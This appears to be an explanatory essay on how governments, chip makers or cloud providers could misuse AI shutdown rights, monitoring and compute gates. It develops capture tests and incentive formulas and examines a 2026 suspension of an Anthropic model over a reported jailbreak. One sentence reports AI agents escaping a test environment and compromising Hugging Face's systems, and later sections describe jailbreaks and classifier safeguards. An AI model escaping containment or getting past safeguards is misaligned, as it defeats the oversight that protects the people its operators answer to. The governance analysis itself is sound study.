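# Capture of AI safety controls by a single holder: shutdown rights, monitoring and compute gates

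## What does it mean to capture an AI safety control?

Suppose a law lets one official suspend any AI model she judges unsafe. She suspends a model whose maker has criticised her government, cites safety as her reason, and leaves an equally capable model from a friendlier company running.

Capturing an AI safety control means using it for the advantage of its holder, or of someone who directs the holder, at the expense of the protected parties. A safety control is a power or mechanism meant to prevent AI from harming people other than the AI's operator, and those people are the protected parties. The holder is the party that can operate the control in practice, regardless of who owns it on paper.

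The official has a near counterpart in a bill before the US Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act would authorise the Secretary of Homeland Security to order the slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary would have to consult two other senior officials, but on that description one person decides. The danger the bill addresses is real. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez (2026) takes this episode as one of his starting points in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of powers to halt machines. Someone has to be able to stop such agents, but whoever holds that power could also use it to stop something else.

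### The controls and their possible holders

Three kinds of control matter here. A shutdown right is the legal or technical ability to suspend, restrict or switch off an AI system, as with the official's order. Monitoring means collecting information about how AI systems or chips are used in order to detect danger. For example, a cloud provider, which rents out computing power, might search its usage records for signs of an undeclared training run. A compute gate is a restriction on who may obtain or use the chips that advanced AI needs, such as a government's refusal to license a chip export.

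| Possible holder | Shutdown right | Monitoring | Compute gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | orders a developer to suspend a model | collects reports of dangerous capabilities | refuses an export licence |
| AI developer | withdraws its own model | screens users' requests | seldom holds one; usually a customer |
| Chip maker | withholds the permission a chip needs to keep running (proposal) | checks where its chips are (proposal) | declines to sell |
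| Cloud provider | suspends a customer's account | records chip-hours and power draw | checks a customer's identity before renting out large clusters |
| International body | lets chips run only while enough governments approve (proposal) | sends inspectors to data centres (proposal) | blocks training runs above an agreed size (proposal) |

The entries range from controls already in use to proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms by readiness. Cloud providers already keep usage records and suspend accounts, and states already run export controls. Off-switches inside chips still need research, and nobody has built a prototype of a training run that starts only with several parties' cryptographic approval. The bottom row consists mostly of designs. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute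 Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power.

The party that decides how a control is used may also be different from the party that operates it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) prefer that regulators set the conditions for large-scale cloud access and that cloud companies enforce them, because a company deciding for itself earns money by granting too much access. A company can therefore benefit from granting access as well as from denying it. This arrangement removes the company's temptation but creates one for the regulator, which now directs a company whose machinery it could not operate itself. This is why the definition of capture includes whoever instructs the holder.

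### Three tests

A use of a control amounts to capture when all of these hold:

1. The control exists to protect people other than its holder.
2. The holder, or someone who directs the holder, gains from the use.
3. The protected parties lose by it, or the use does nothing for them.

A safety control must have a protective purpose, so ordinary market power does not count as one. A cloud provider that doubles its prices may be abusing its position, but it is not exercising a safety control. Export controls are harder to classify because they can serve security, trade and diplomacy at once. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that US controls tied to computing power never defined what they were supposed to prevent, which allowed debate over them to shift from threats to industrial competitiveness and deal-making. If so, the statute's purpose does little to settle whether a measure is a safety control.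 It seems better to go by the justification the holder gives on each occasion, so that a government is operating a safety control when it cites danger as its reason for closing a gate, but not when it openly cites its trade balance.

Gain covers more than money. A weaker rival, a silenced opponent or a look at someone else's plans will do.

The official's order takes a service from the public, the protected party, without making them any safer, because an equally capable model is still running. The public may also lose protection over time, because people resist a control whose holder they distrust. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the policy researcher Lennart Heim, who observed that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from adopting the chips that contain it. If those countries bought other chips, the control would reach fewer machines when someone needed it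 for a legitimate reason.

### Four things that resemble capture

An honest error differs from capture in that nobody gains from it. Perez gives the example of the stop button beside an escalator, which anyone present may press. Pressing it without cause, which Perez calls wrongful activation, can injure riders, but a mistaken press benefits nobody. The opposite failure is to leave the button unpressed when the escalator should be stopped. In February 2026 a man fell and became caught at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed the marked button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and the man died ten days later. Any account of capture should include the harm from such delays, because most safeguards against misuse (a second signature, a hearing, a waiting period) also slow down honest users. Failure to stop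 may be the usual case among AI incidents. Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. However, the incidents come from a database of harms, which probably omits dangers that somebody halted in time.

Theft differs from capture because the wrongdoer comes from outside. Sastry and colleagues warn that remote kill switches create security risks, and that a central store of information about computing would attract bad actors. An intruder with stolen keys can operate a control for a while, and the damage may look the same as in capture. Better security protects against theft, but not against a holder who obtained the keys legitimately.

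Capture of a control differs from regulatory capture, which is industry influence over a regulator. A company that lobbies for a lax standard, or for one that only large companies can afford to meet, shapes the rules, but the regulator still applies them in good faith. The remedies differ here too. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes that AI companies report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, and that the expert groups that act on a report be independent of the company that filed it, with recusal rules for company staff. Such rules limit a company's influence over the process but would not stop the government from misusing the reports. The two problems overlap when a company persuades the regulator to use a particular control against a particular rival, because the company then directs the holder and all three tests can be met.

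The last of the four is lawful use that happens to benefit the holder. A cloud provider that develops its own models might cut off a competing customer that is building tools for computer crime. The provider benefits, but so do the people the criminals would have robbed, and this is not capture. A fair check is whether the provider would have treated a friendly customer the same way. But lawful use can still be capture. What the official at the start did was capture, even if she stayed within the letter of her statute.

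### Motive and its outward signs

That check concerns a decision nobody made, so it is seldom possible to run. Officials can sign the same order out of spite or fear, and a single decision may have several motives. Advanced AI is also capable enough that the holder can nearly always cite some safety reason, and the holder may have much of the evidence. Perez lists "epistemic standing", the question of whose knowledge counts in starting or contesting a stop, among the four things that a law on stopping has to settle, and he finds that current AI law leaves most of this unsettled. Without a standard, an outsider cannot show that the holder departed from one. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein as saying that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent framework for when, or by what standard,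 to use it.

Outward signs have to stand in for motive, and each has an innocent explanation that a fair observer would want to exclude.

Selective use means acting against one party but not against others who pose the same danger. It may only mean that a small staff had to start somewhere. Missing reasons are a sign of capture because a holder with good grounds can usually state them, although stating them in full might show attackers where the weakness lies. Self-exemption means that a holder can apply a control to others without being subject to it, as when a government inspects every large data centre except its own. Sastry and colleagues note that military data centres are especially sensitive to disclosure, so some exemptions are legitimate, but an exempt party also avoids the check that would show whether its exemption was justified.

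Terms unrelated to the danger are, I would say, too strong a phrase for some bargains and exactly right for others.

In August 2025 the US government let the chip makers Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, an arrangement that Gomes describes as legally contested. The payment did not reduce any danger the chips posed in Chinese hands, and if they posed none, there was no safety reason to restrict them. A defender can reply that the danger was small enough to trade against other interests. Gomes reads the deal as a sign that governments will use commercial mechanisms as tools of governance.

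The same case can offer evidence both for and against capture. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced the suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 without disclosing a specific finding. But according to Perez, access returned after the company had blocked the bypass that the government complained of. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

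How much a sign should move an observer depends on how much more often it accompanies capture than honest use. In the notation of probability:

odds of capture after the sign = odds before × P(sign | capture) ÷ P(sign | honest use)

If, to use invented figures, 90 per cent of captured orders and 60 per cent of honest ones come without published reasons, the lack of reasons multiplies the odds of capture by only 1.5. If holders demand an unrelated payment in 30 per cent of captured cases and 1 per cent of honest ones, such a demand multiplies the odds by 30. Nobody has measured the real rates, but the comparison explains why secrecy is weak evidence of capture in national security, where it is routine. An observer also cannot multiply the figures for several signs together, because the signs are not independent. For example, a holder who publishes nothing also conceals whom it has spared.

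### What the holder can gain

The advantages take five main forms. A holder can exclude rivals by denying them chips or keeping their models off the market. It can extract money or concessions in return for permission. It can gather information. Sastry and colleagues point out that a competitor who knows how much computing power went into a model can tell how large an investment would reproduce it, and that cloud customers already want assurance that their provider is not stealing their intellectual property. The holder can punish critics, as the official did. It can also exempt itself, which is an advantage as well as a sign of capture, because a limit on training that binds every other developer gives the holder a lead.

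### How the worry entered the literature

Sastry and colleagues published the best-known version of this warning in February 2024. The group of nineteen, several of them at OpenAI, was arguing for the governance of computing power, so their warning is more telling than an opponent's would be. They called such governance a double-edged sword that could serve safety but could also "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". They cited Thierer and Howard, who had written on the dangers of centralised control in 2023. They did not claim that such abuse was already happening. Control over computation was then fairly widely distributed, they wrote, and the companies that supplied it did not seem to use their position for political or ideological purposes, "though perhaps they will in the future".

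Papers from 2026 repeat the warning and describe the mechanisms in more detail. Gomes quotes the 2024 sentence and lists surveillance of legitimate research, suppression of commercial competitors and politically motivated denial of computing power as possible abuses. He calls the concern "not hypothetical", but he supports this with a 2024 analysis by Vipra of what effective hardware controls would make possible, not with recorded cases of abuse. Ansari adds that authority to disable chips remotely would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would refuse to accept.

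One reply is that such fears are exaggerated, because independent courts in liberal democracies enforce basic rights and a government bent on censorship can simply ban a model. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the techniques that make AI models behave as intended could serve censors, describes this view. It also acknowledges that the constitutional protection of speech in the United States might shield private companies that manipulate their own systems, so the argument is more reassuring about governments than about firms. A second reply, in *The Closing Window* (2026), addresses the opposite danger, that states will lose the ability to restrain AI at all, for example because they can no longer track the hardware or trust the methods for monitoring it.

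## When does a protective control pay the party that holds it?

The official who suspends a critic's model takes a risk, because a court may overturn her order and punish her. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on four quantities. Let g be the holder's gain per day from the misuse, T the number of days until someone reverses it, p the chance that someone catches and punishes the holder, and L the penalty. Misuse pays when

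g × T > p × L

The left side is the total gain, and the right side is the holder's expected penalty. With illustrative values of g = 2, p = 0.1 and L = 100, and gains and penalties in the same unit, an order that stands for 18 days produces a gain of 36 against an expected penalty of 10. If a court lifts the order after 3 days, the gain is only 6, so misuse is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is p × L ÷ g, which here is 5 days.

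| Illustrative case | Gain (g × T) | Expected penalty (p × L) | Does misuse pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order stands for 18 days | 36 | 10 | yes |
| A court lifts the order after 3 days | 6 | 10 | no |
| 18 days, but the chance of punishment is 0.4 | 36 | 40 | no |
| 18 days, but the penalty is 400 | 36 | 40 | no |
| 18 days, but the target finds a substitute and g falls to 0.5 | 9 | 10 | no |

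On these numbers, a heavier penalty deters an abuser as well as quick reversal does, but it also discourages an honest official, who gains nothing personally from a justified order. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a court will mistake her for an abuser, her expected penalty is 2 when the penalty is 100 and 8 when it is 400, so she is safest if she never uses the control. Quick reversal does not expose her to this risk, though the public loses protection whenever a court lifts a justified order by mistake.

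Six conditions make misuse more likely: a vague trigger, freedom to choose targets, the holder's ability to exempt itself, secrecy, no alternative for those affected, and harm that comes before any review. Each does so by changing one or more of the four quantities.

### Why the gain can be large and the resistance small

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) examines what the state's exclusive legal power to forbid and compel is worth to an industry. It lists four things an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that affect competing or complementary products, and fixed prices. The US oil industry, for example, had obtained import quotas that cost consumers 5 billion dollars a year, although by Stigler's estimate 2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He argued that the industry preferred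 quotas because refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. His general hypothesis was that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and a shutdown right or a compute gate can give its holder that control.

The losers put up with it because voters decide rarely, and on many issues at once, so a citizen has little reason to study a policy that costs her a few dollars. Stigler concluded that when a policy injures each outsider only slightly, it is not worthwhile for the outsiders to discover the injury and fight it. This keeps p low. He looked for the effect in occupational licensing, which shuts out unlicensed competitors. Veterinarians were the only occupation in his sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. However, he conceded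 that his statistical results on licensing were not robust, and more than half of the coefficients were not significant.

If people are less able to resist a loss when it is spread thinly among them, the users of a suspended AI model are poorly placed to resist, because each of them loses only a little. The developer loses a great deal and can fight the suspension if it can afford lawyers. The holder of a shutdown right should therefore expect more trouble from suspending a large company's model than a start-up's.

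Stigler's best-known sentence is that industry, as a rule, acquires regulation and has it run primarily for its own benefit. A ProMarket reassessment fifty years later lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and cites that sentence as the main example. His reasoning also concerns regulatory capture, so it applies to a safety control only where an industry can direct the control's use or where the holder is itself a competitor.

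### Rules that leave the holder free to choose

A trigger is the event that entitles a holder to act. If a statute requires only that a system be "unsafe", almost any order complies with it, and p falls because nobody can prove a breach. The standard example is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline. Stigler noted that it had not admitted any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In 1975 Donald Baker, an antitrust official at the Justice Department, told a Senate hearing that "the fault lies with the discretion the agency has and the use of it". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote him and consider the board the closest case to proven capture, though they find that even here it is hard to prove what the airlines did.

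A precise trigger, such as a specified result in a named test, would let a court check whether an order met the standard, but it would leave the holder unable to act against dangers the drafters had not foreseen.

Freedom to choose targets raises g, because the holder can restrict a rival and exempt a friend. Stigler found an example in the truck regulations of the early 1930s. Every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, and heavy trucks do damage roads. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. A truck wears out the road equally in both cases, but only a truck running between stations competed with the trains.

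Stigler found that states set lower truck weight limits where rail hauls were short, which is where trucks threatened the railways most. For four-wheel trucks, he also found higher limits where the roads were better and where farmers owned many trucks. So the limits reflected both a real protective purpose and the railways' interest, and this mix is probably usual. If a holder had to treat equally dangerous systems alike, any action it took against a rival would also apply to its friends, and g would shrink. The drawback is that a small agency might have to act against everyone or against no one.

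Self-exemption raises g by sparing the holder its own restrictions. A cloud provider whose own models must pass the same checks as its customers' models restricts itself each time it tightens them. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, a study of how states exploit economic networks, observe that people at home may resist a new power of surveillance or coercion because they fear it will be turned on them. Consistent with this, US citizens, who could vote, got firmer protection than allies abroad after Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of US electronic surveillance in 2013. Legal reforms partly limited the government's access to citizens' data, while allies received a presidential directive meant to reassure them. Without self-exemption, a holder has a reason for restraint, but it may also hesitate to act on a real danger when acting would restrict its own work.

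### A hub that nobody can avoid

The lack of an alternative matters because a target that can go elsewhere loses little, so the holder can demand little from it. Farrell and Newman explain how alternatives disappear without anyone planning it. Businesses join the network that already has the most members, each new member makes it more useful to the next, and in time a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can then read what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

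The main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. A group of European and US banks set it up in 1973 because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopolistic position and made it open its network more widely. This brought in more members, which made everyone more dependent on SWIFT. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

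Governments sought SWIFT's records as early as 1992, when the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, asked for access. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier like a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a duplicate data centre in Virginia. The arrangement stayed secret until the *New York Times* reported it in June 2006.

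Secrecy lowers p and lengthens T, since nobody can challenge a practice they do not know about, but it does not prove misuse. The Treasury was looking for terrorist money, and the European Commission, after a joint review, judged the programme important and efficient. Earlier publicity would have let European critics raise civil-liberties objections years sooner, but it would also have given the people the Treasury was tracking a reason to move their money by other routes.

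In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions against SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March the European Union banned that service, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. This hurt Iran enough that its foreign minister made reconnection a priority in the negotiations over the country's nuclear programme. In 2018 the United States left the resulting agreement and threatened to restore the restrictions, despite European opposition. SWIFT dropped key Iranian institutions in response, though it publicly said it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

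This case is stronger evidence of how much leverage a hub confers than of capture or misuse. In 2012 both governments could say that they were protecting people from an Iranian bomb. By 2018 two powers with authority over the same hub disagreed about whether cutting off the banks still protected anyone, and the outcome followed US pressure rather than a shared judgment of the danger.

Dependence also doesn't explain every case. Oil markets have too many sellers for there to be a single point of control. US companies ran many of the internet's hubs, and the United States watched a great deal of traffic but largely refrained from cutting anyone off. Farrell and Newman say this was because it lacked the domestic legal machinery for cutoffs and because successive administrations believed that an open network served US interests.

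Their theory concerns states, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, applies the definition to any "actor" with such a position in a network, which would include a cloud provider or a chip maker.

Where people can leave, g falls. But a control that everyone can escape protects nobody, because dangerous customers can leave too. Heavy use of a control also drives people to build alternatives, even at some expense. By 2018 German politicians were discussing a European payment channel, and Russia was reportedly interested in one of its own. Misuse therefore reduces the holder's future influence, a loss that p × L does not include. That prospect should restrain a holder who expects to keep the control for decades much more than an official who leaves office next year.

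### Harm before review

If an order takes effect at once and review comes afterwards, the holder gains g for every day of delay. If review comes first, T is zero and the holder gains nothing, but the danger continues while the reviewers deliberate. Even a day is a long time when AI agents are already breaking into another company's systems. Review procedures also cost money in less urgent fields. Stigler cites research by Robert Gerwig, who found that gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 per cent more than gas sold within a state because of the expense and delay of federal reviews.

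Quick reversal achieves less when the gain survives it. Customers who moved to a competitor during a suspension may not come back. Let G stand for such lasting gains, so that misuse pays when

g × T + G > p × L

In the three-day case above, the daily gains total 6 and the expected penalty is 10, so any lasting gain above 4 makes misuse profitable again. For monitoring, the lasting gain G may be nearly all of the gain. A cloud provider that has studied a rival's usage records keeps what it learned even after a court orders it to stop, so a short T does little to deter this misuse. Preventing the provider from reading the records would be more effective.

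A threat can also succeed without being carried out. In 2018 the United States got what it wanted from SWIFT without sanctioning it. A developer who hears privately that its model may fail the next safety review can soften its public criticism right away. There is then no order for a court to reverse, so T has no meaning, and p is close to zero because the threat may leave no record. Companies can also put pressure on regulators. Carpenter and Moss mention theoretical models, including one by Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella, in which companies scare a well-meaning regulator with political or legal retaliation.

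The inequality also applies only when the holder knows it is misusing the control, and some holders sincerely believe they serve the public. Regulators who deal with an industry every day may come to share its assumptions, a process the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. An official in this position does not weigh p × L, because she sees nothing to punish. Penalties will not deter her, but reversal still limits the damage because it does not depend on what she believes.

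### Benefit is not proof

Misuse may be profitable and still not have happened. Carpenter and Moss, who edited their volume after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, complain that observers diagnose capture far too readily, usually by noticing who came out ahead. They offer a stricter definition, in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To show this, an investigator has to do three things:

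1. State what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused part of the move.

Much of the best-known evidence for regulatory capture does not establish it. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things as the railways did. Scholars have cited the letter as a sign of capture ever since, but it contains only a prediction by an interested party. A century later the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile companies no longer wanted the federal limits on cotton dust changed once they had met them, and he inferred that the limits kept newcomers out.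 Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any US law, or public support for the limits might also explain the companies' position.

Safety rules very often favour somebody. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules with real health or safety benefits, such as drug testing, can still impose high costs, which large companies bear far more easily than small ones. AI controls also favour somebody, because suspending any model helps its competitors. Of the three tests for capture, the requirement that the holder or its director gain is therefore easy to meet, so a finding of capture depends mostly on whether the protected parties lost.

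In the case of the official and her critic, an investigator would first write down which test results justify suspension, then show that the critic's model and the friendly company's model scored alike, and then look for messages or meetings that explain the difference in treatment. Carpenter and Moss accept that their demand for proof of intent may miss real cases. With secret controls, it will probably miss many. A historian can reasonably accept those misses before accusing someone, but a legislature designing a control has no misconduct to prove yet and can ask instead whether the holder would gain from misusing it.

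Moss and Carpenter distinguish between strong and weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced. Under weak capture, the regulation still does more good than harm, but less good than it could. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. If that holds for AI, evidence that a holder has used a shutdown right for its own benefit would usually be a reason to repair the right rather than abolish it.

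They also describe corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules loosened or left unenforced. The counterpart here is a holder who profits by leaving a control unused. The inequality still applies, with g as the daily reward for doing nothing. p is likely to be small because outsiders rarely notice when the holder doesn't issue an order.

### Who might direct the holder

AI companies can more easily steer a regulator that depends on them for its knowledge of AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes this risk to fast innovation, the information gap between companies and officials, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Officials who recognise that they lack expertise seek advice from the dominant companies, which have their own interests.

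*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways, identified by earlier scholars, that AI companies can influence research and oversight. Companies can control the data and computing power that research needs, fund academics and sponsor their conferences. They can also overwhelm an agency with technical material that only well-funded participants can produce, a tactic known as information capture. Technical claims about safety can also steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit the companies.

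Tran and colleagues then tested whether companies were overwhelming agencies with evidence through public comments, one possible route to information capture. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the cited sources. At equal length, business comments introduced less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

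That result concerns what reaches an agency. Other research, on how US agencies respond to comments in rulemaking, points both ways. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love's study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. In any case, a company that wanted a rival's model suspended would have little reason to put the request in a public file.

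Other groups may be more likely than technology companies to use safety controls for their own benefit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors in recent decades, and have more often turned existing regulation to their advantage. It predicts that a central AI regulator would face pressure from the many groups whose income AI threatens, including universities, lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. Any of these could ask the regulator to restrict a capable model on grounds of safety.

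## Have governments used their powers over AI models for other ends?

Two US cases from 2026 come closest to the story of the official and her critic. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to take its two newest models offline. Three months earlier the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, had excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Officials cited national security both times. Two cases involving one company and one administration are not enough to show how often governments misuse such powers, but they provide real decisions on which to try the three tests for capture. In the Defense Department case, two courts reached opposite conclusions on much the same facts.

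### A rule about foreigners that cut off everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to only a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. It made Fable 5 generally available, with the strongest safeguards it had built so far.

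The directive arrived at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Export law can apply to people inside the country because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans, to be sure it complied.

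An export control therefore worked as a shutdown right, although its wording covered only some users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation and tells developers to consider whether they need internal controls on nationality. A developer with such controls could keep serving Americans under a similar order, but it would first have to identify all its users, which would be a new form of monitoring.

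### What the reported jailbreak could do

The letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. At that point, the company had received only verbal evidence of one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Ma (2026) reported on 13 June that a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the findings did not think the research was aimed at offensive purposes.

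Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud, so it loses money when the models go offline, but it also develops competing models. If it took the report to officials to remove a competitor, it was directing the government's use of its power, and the suspension would look much more like capture. Anthropic wrote only that the government "became aware" of the report, without saying who passed it on, and named Amazon among the partners that helped it review the evidence. These details are too little to support an accusation, and security researchers ought to look for flaws in new models and report them.

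Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding from the first day. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In its later tests, less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

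Fable 5's safeguards rely partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. A narrow jailbreak may therefore get some blocked requests through without unlocking the dangerous abilities the safeguards protect, and Anthropic put the Amazon technique in this category. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once, would be far worse. No tester had found one for Fable 5, though the company expected that somebody eventually would.

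Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order implied. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so treating the discovery of one as grounds for a recall would halt new releases across the industry. The company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

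### The case for the order and the case against it

The government had a serious argument for its action on 12 June. The model's maker rated its offensive abilities above those of nearly every human expert, and only safeguards kept the public from using them. Within three days of release, somebody had got past part of those safeguards. Officials could not yet know how much of the model the technique exposed. If it exposed the full model, attackers could collect flaws during each day of delay and keep them afterwards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration said it feared hostile actors would jailbreak the models. Explaining the technique in the letter might have helped such actors, but explaining it confidentially to Anthropic would not have.

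Critics can argue that the order was poorly matched to the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom a rule about foreign nationals was never meant to stop. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards gave them little they didn't already have. A defender could answer that export law was the tool available, and that foreign access to the underlying model was a separate concern.

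Selective use is harder to interpret here than in the example of the imaginary official. Models that could do everything in the Amazon report stayed on the market, which suggests that the order removed very little danger. But some of those models were Anthropic's own, and officials who wanted to hurt the company could have targeted those too. Officials worried about one unusually capable model would have done roughly what these did. Still, targeting only the newest model could also fit an intent to hurt the company, because that is the model whose loss harms a developer most.

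The length of the controls weakens the government's case. A stop of a few days, while specialists found out whether weaker models could do the same things, would have been easy to defend, but the controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic had said on the first evening that GPT-5.5 matched the reported capability, and a government laboratory could have checked this. Officials were right not to take the word of an interested party, but that was a reason to test the claim quickly.

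### What Anthropic changed and what it promised

The government let Mythos 5 return first, approving access on 26 June for a set of US organisations (more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much broader aim than closing a bypass.

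In the meantime Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

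The 99 per cent figure measures how well Fable 5 resists one technique, not how much safer the public became. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. A user who can't get the answer from Fable 5 may therefore get it from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards block the request. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published an estimate of how many attacks the suspension prevented.

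Anthropic made four commitments alongside the announcement:

1. to give designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with company staff to help test them;
2. to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to share its threat reports before publication;
3. to set up teams for joint research and supply a significant amount of computing power for government testing;
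4. to work towards a common, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and Anthropic did not describe any of it as a condition for lifting the controls. All four items concern the danger that officials had cited, unlike the revenue share that the government took on chip licences.

### Was the suspension capture?

The order meets the first test. Officials justified it by a danger the model posed to others, so they were using a safety control, even if export law also serves other purposes.

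The second test is who gained. The government gained the promise of an earlier look at unreleased models, staff and computing power for its own testing, and leverage over a company that had resisted it. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and he notes that the risk of another shutdown threatened the company's plans to sell shares to the public. Any successful use of the power would bring gains of this kind, whether or not it was honest. If the requests came before the directive, they count slightly in the government's favour, because it tried a milder measure first.

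On the third test, the evidence leans against the government. Users lost the models for more than two weeks, and Anthropic's comparisons suggest that this gave them almost no protection. But most of those figures come from Anthropic itself, which lost business, and they became public afterwards. Even if the suspension was unnecessary, it was an honest error if officials believed in the danger, and no document or witness has shown that they did not. The suspension is best described as an unproven case of a government using its powers for other ends. A published threshold for jailbreaks would have made it much easier to judge. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a severity scale after the suspension. It scores a technique on how far it goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

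### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

The older dispute left a much larger record because Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets without a human decision. In those years the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

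In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with large amounts of data. Amodei offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

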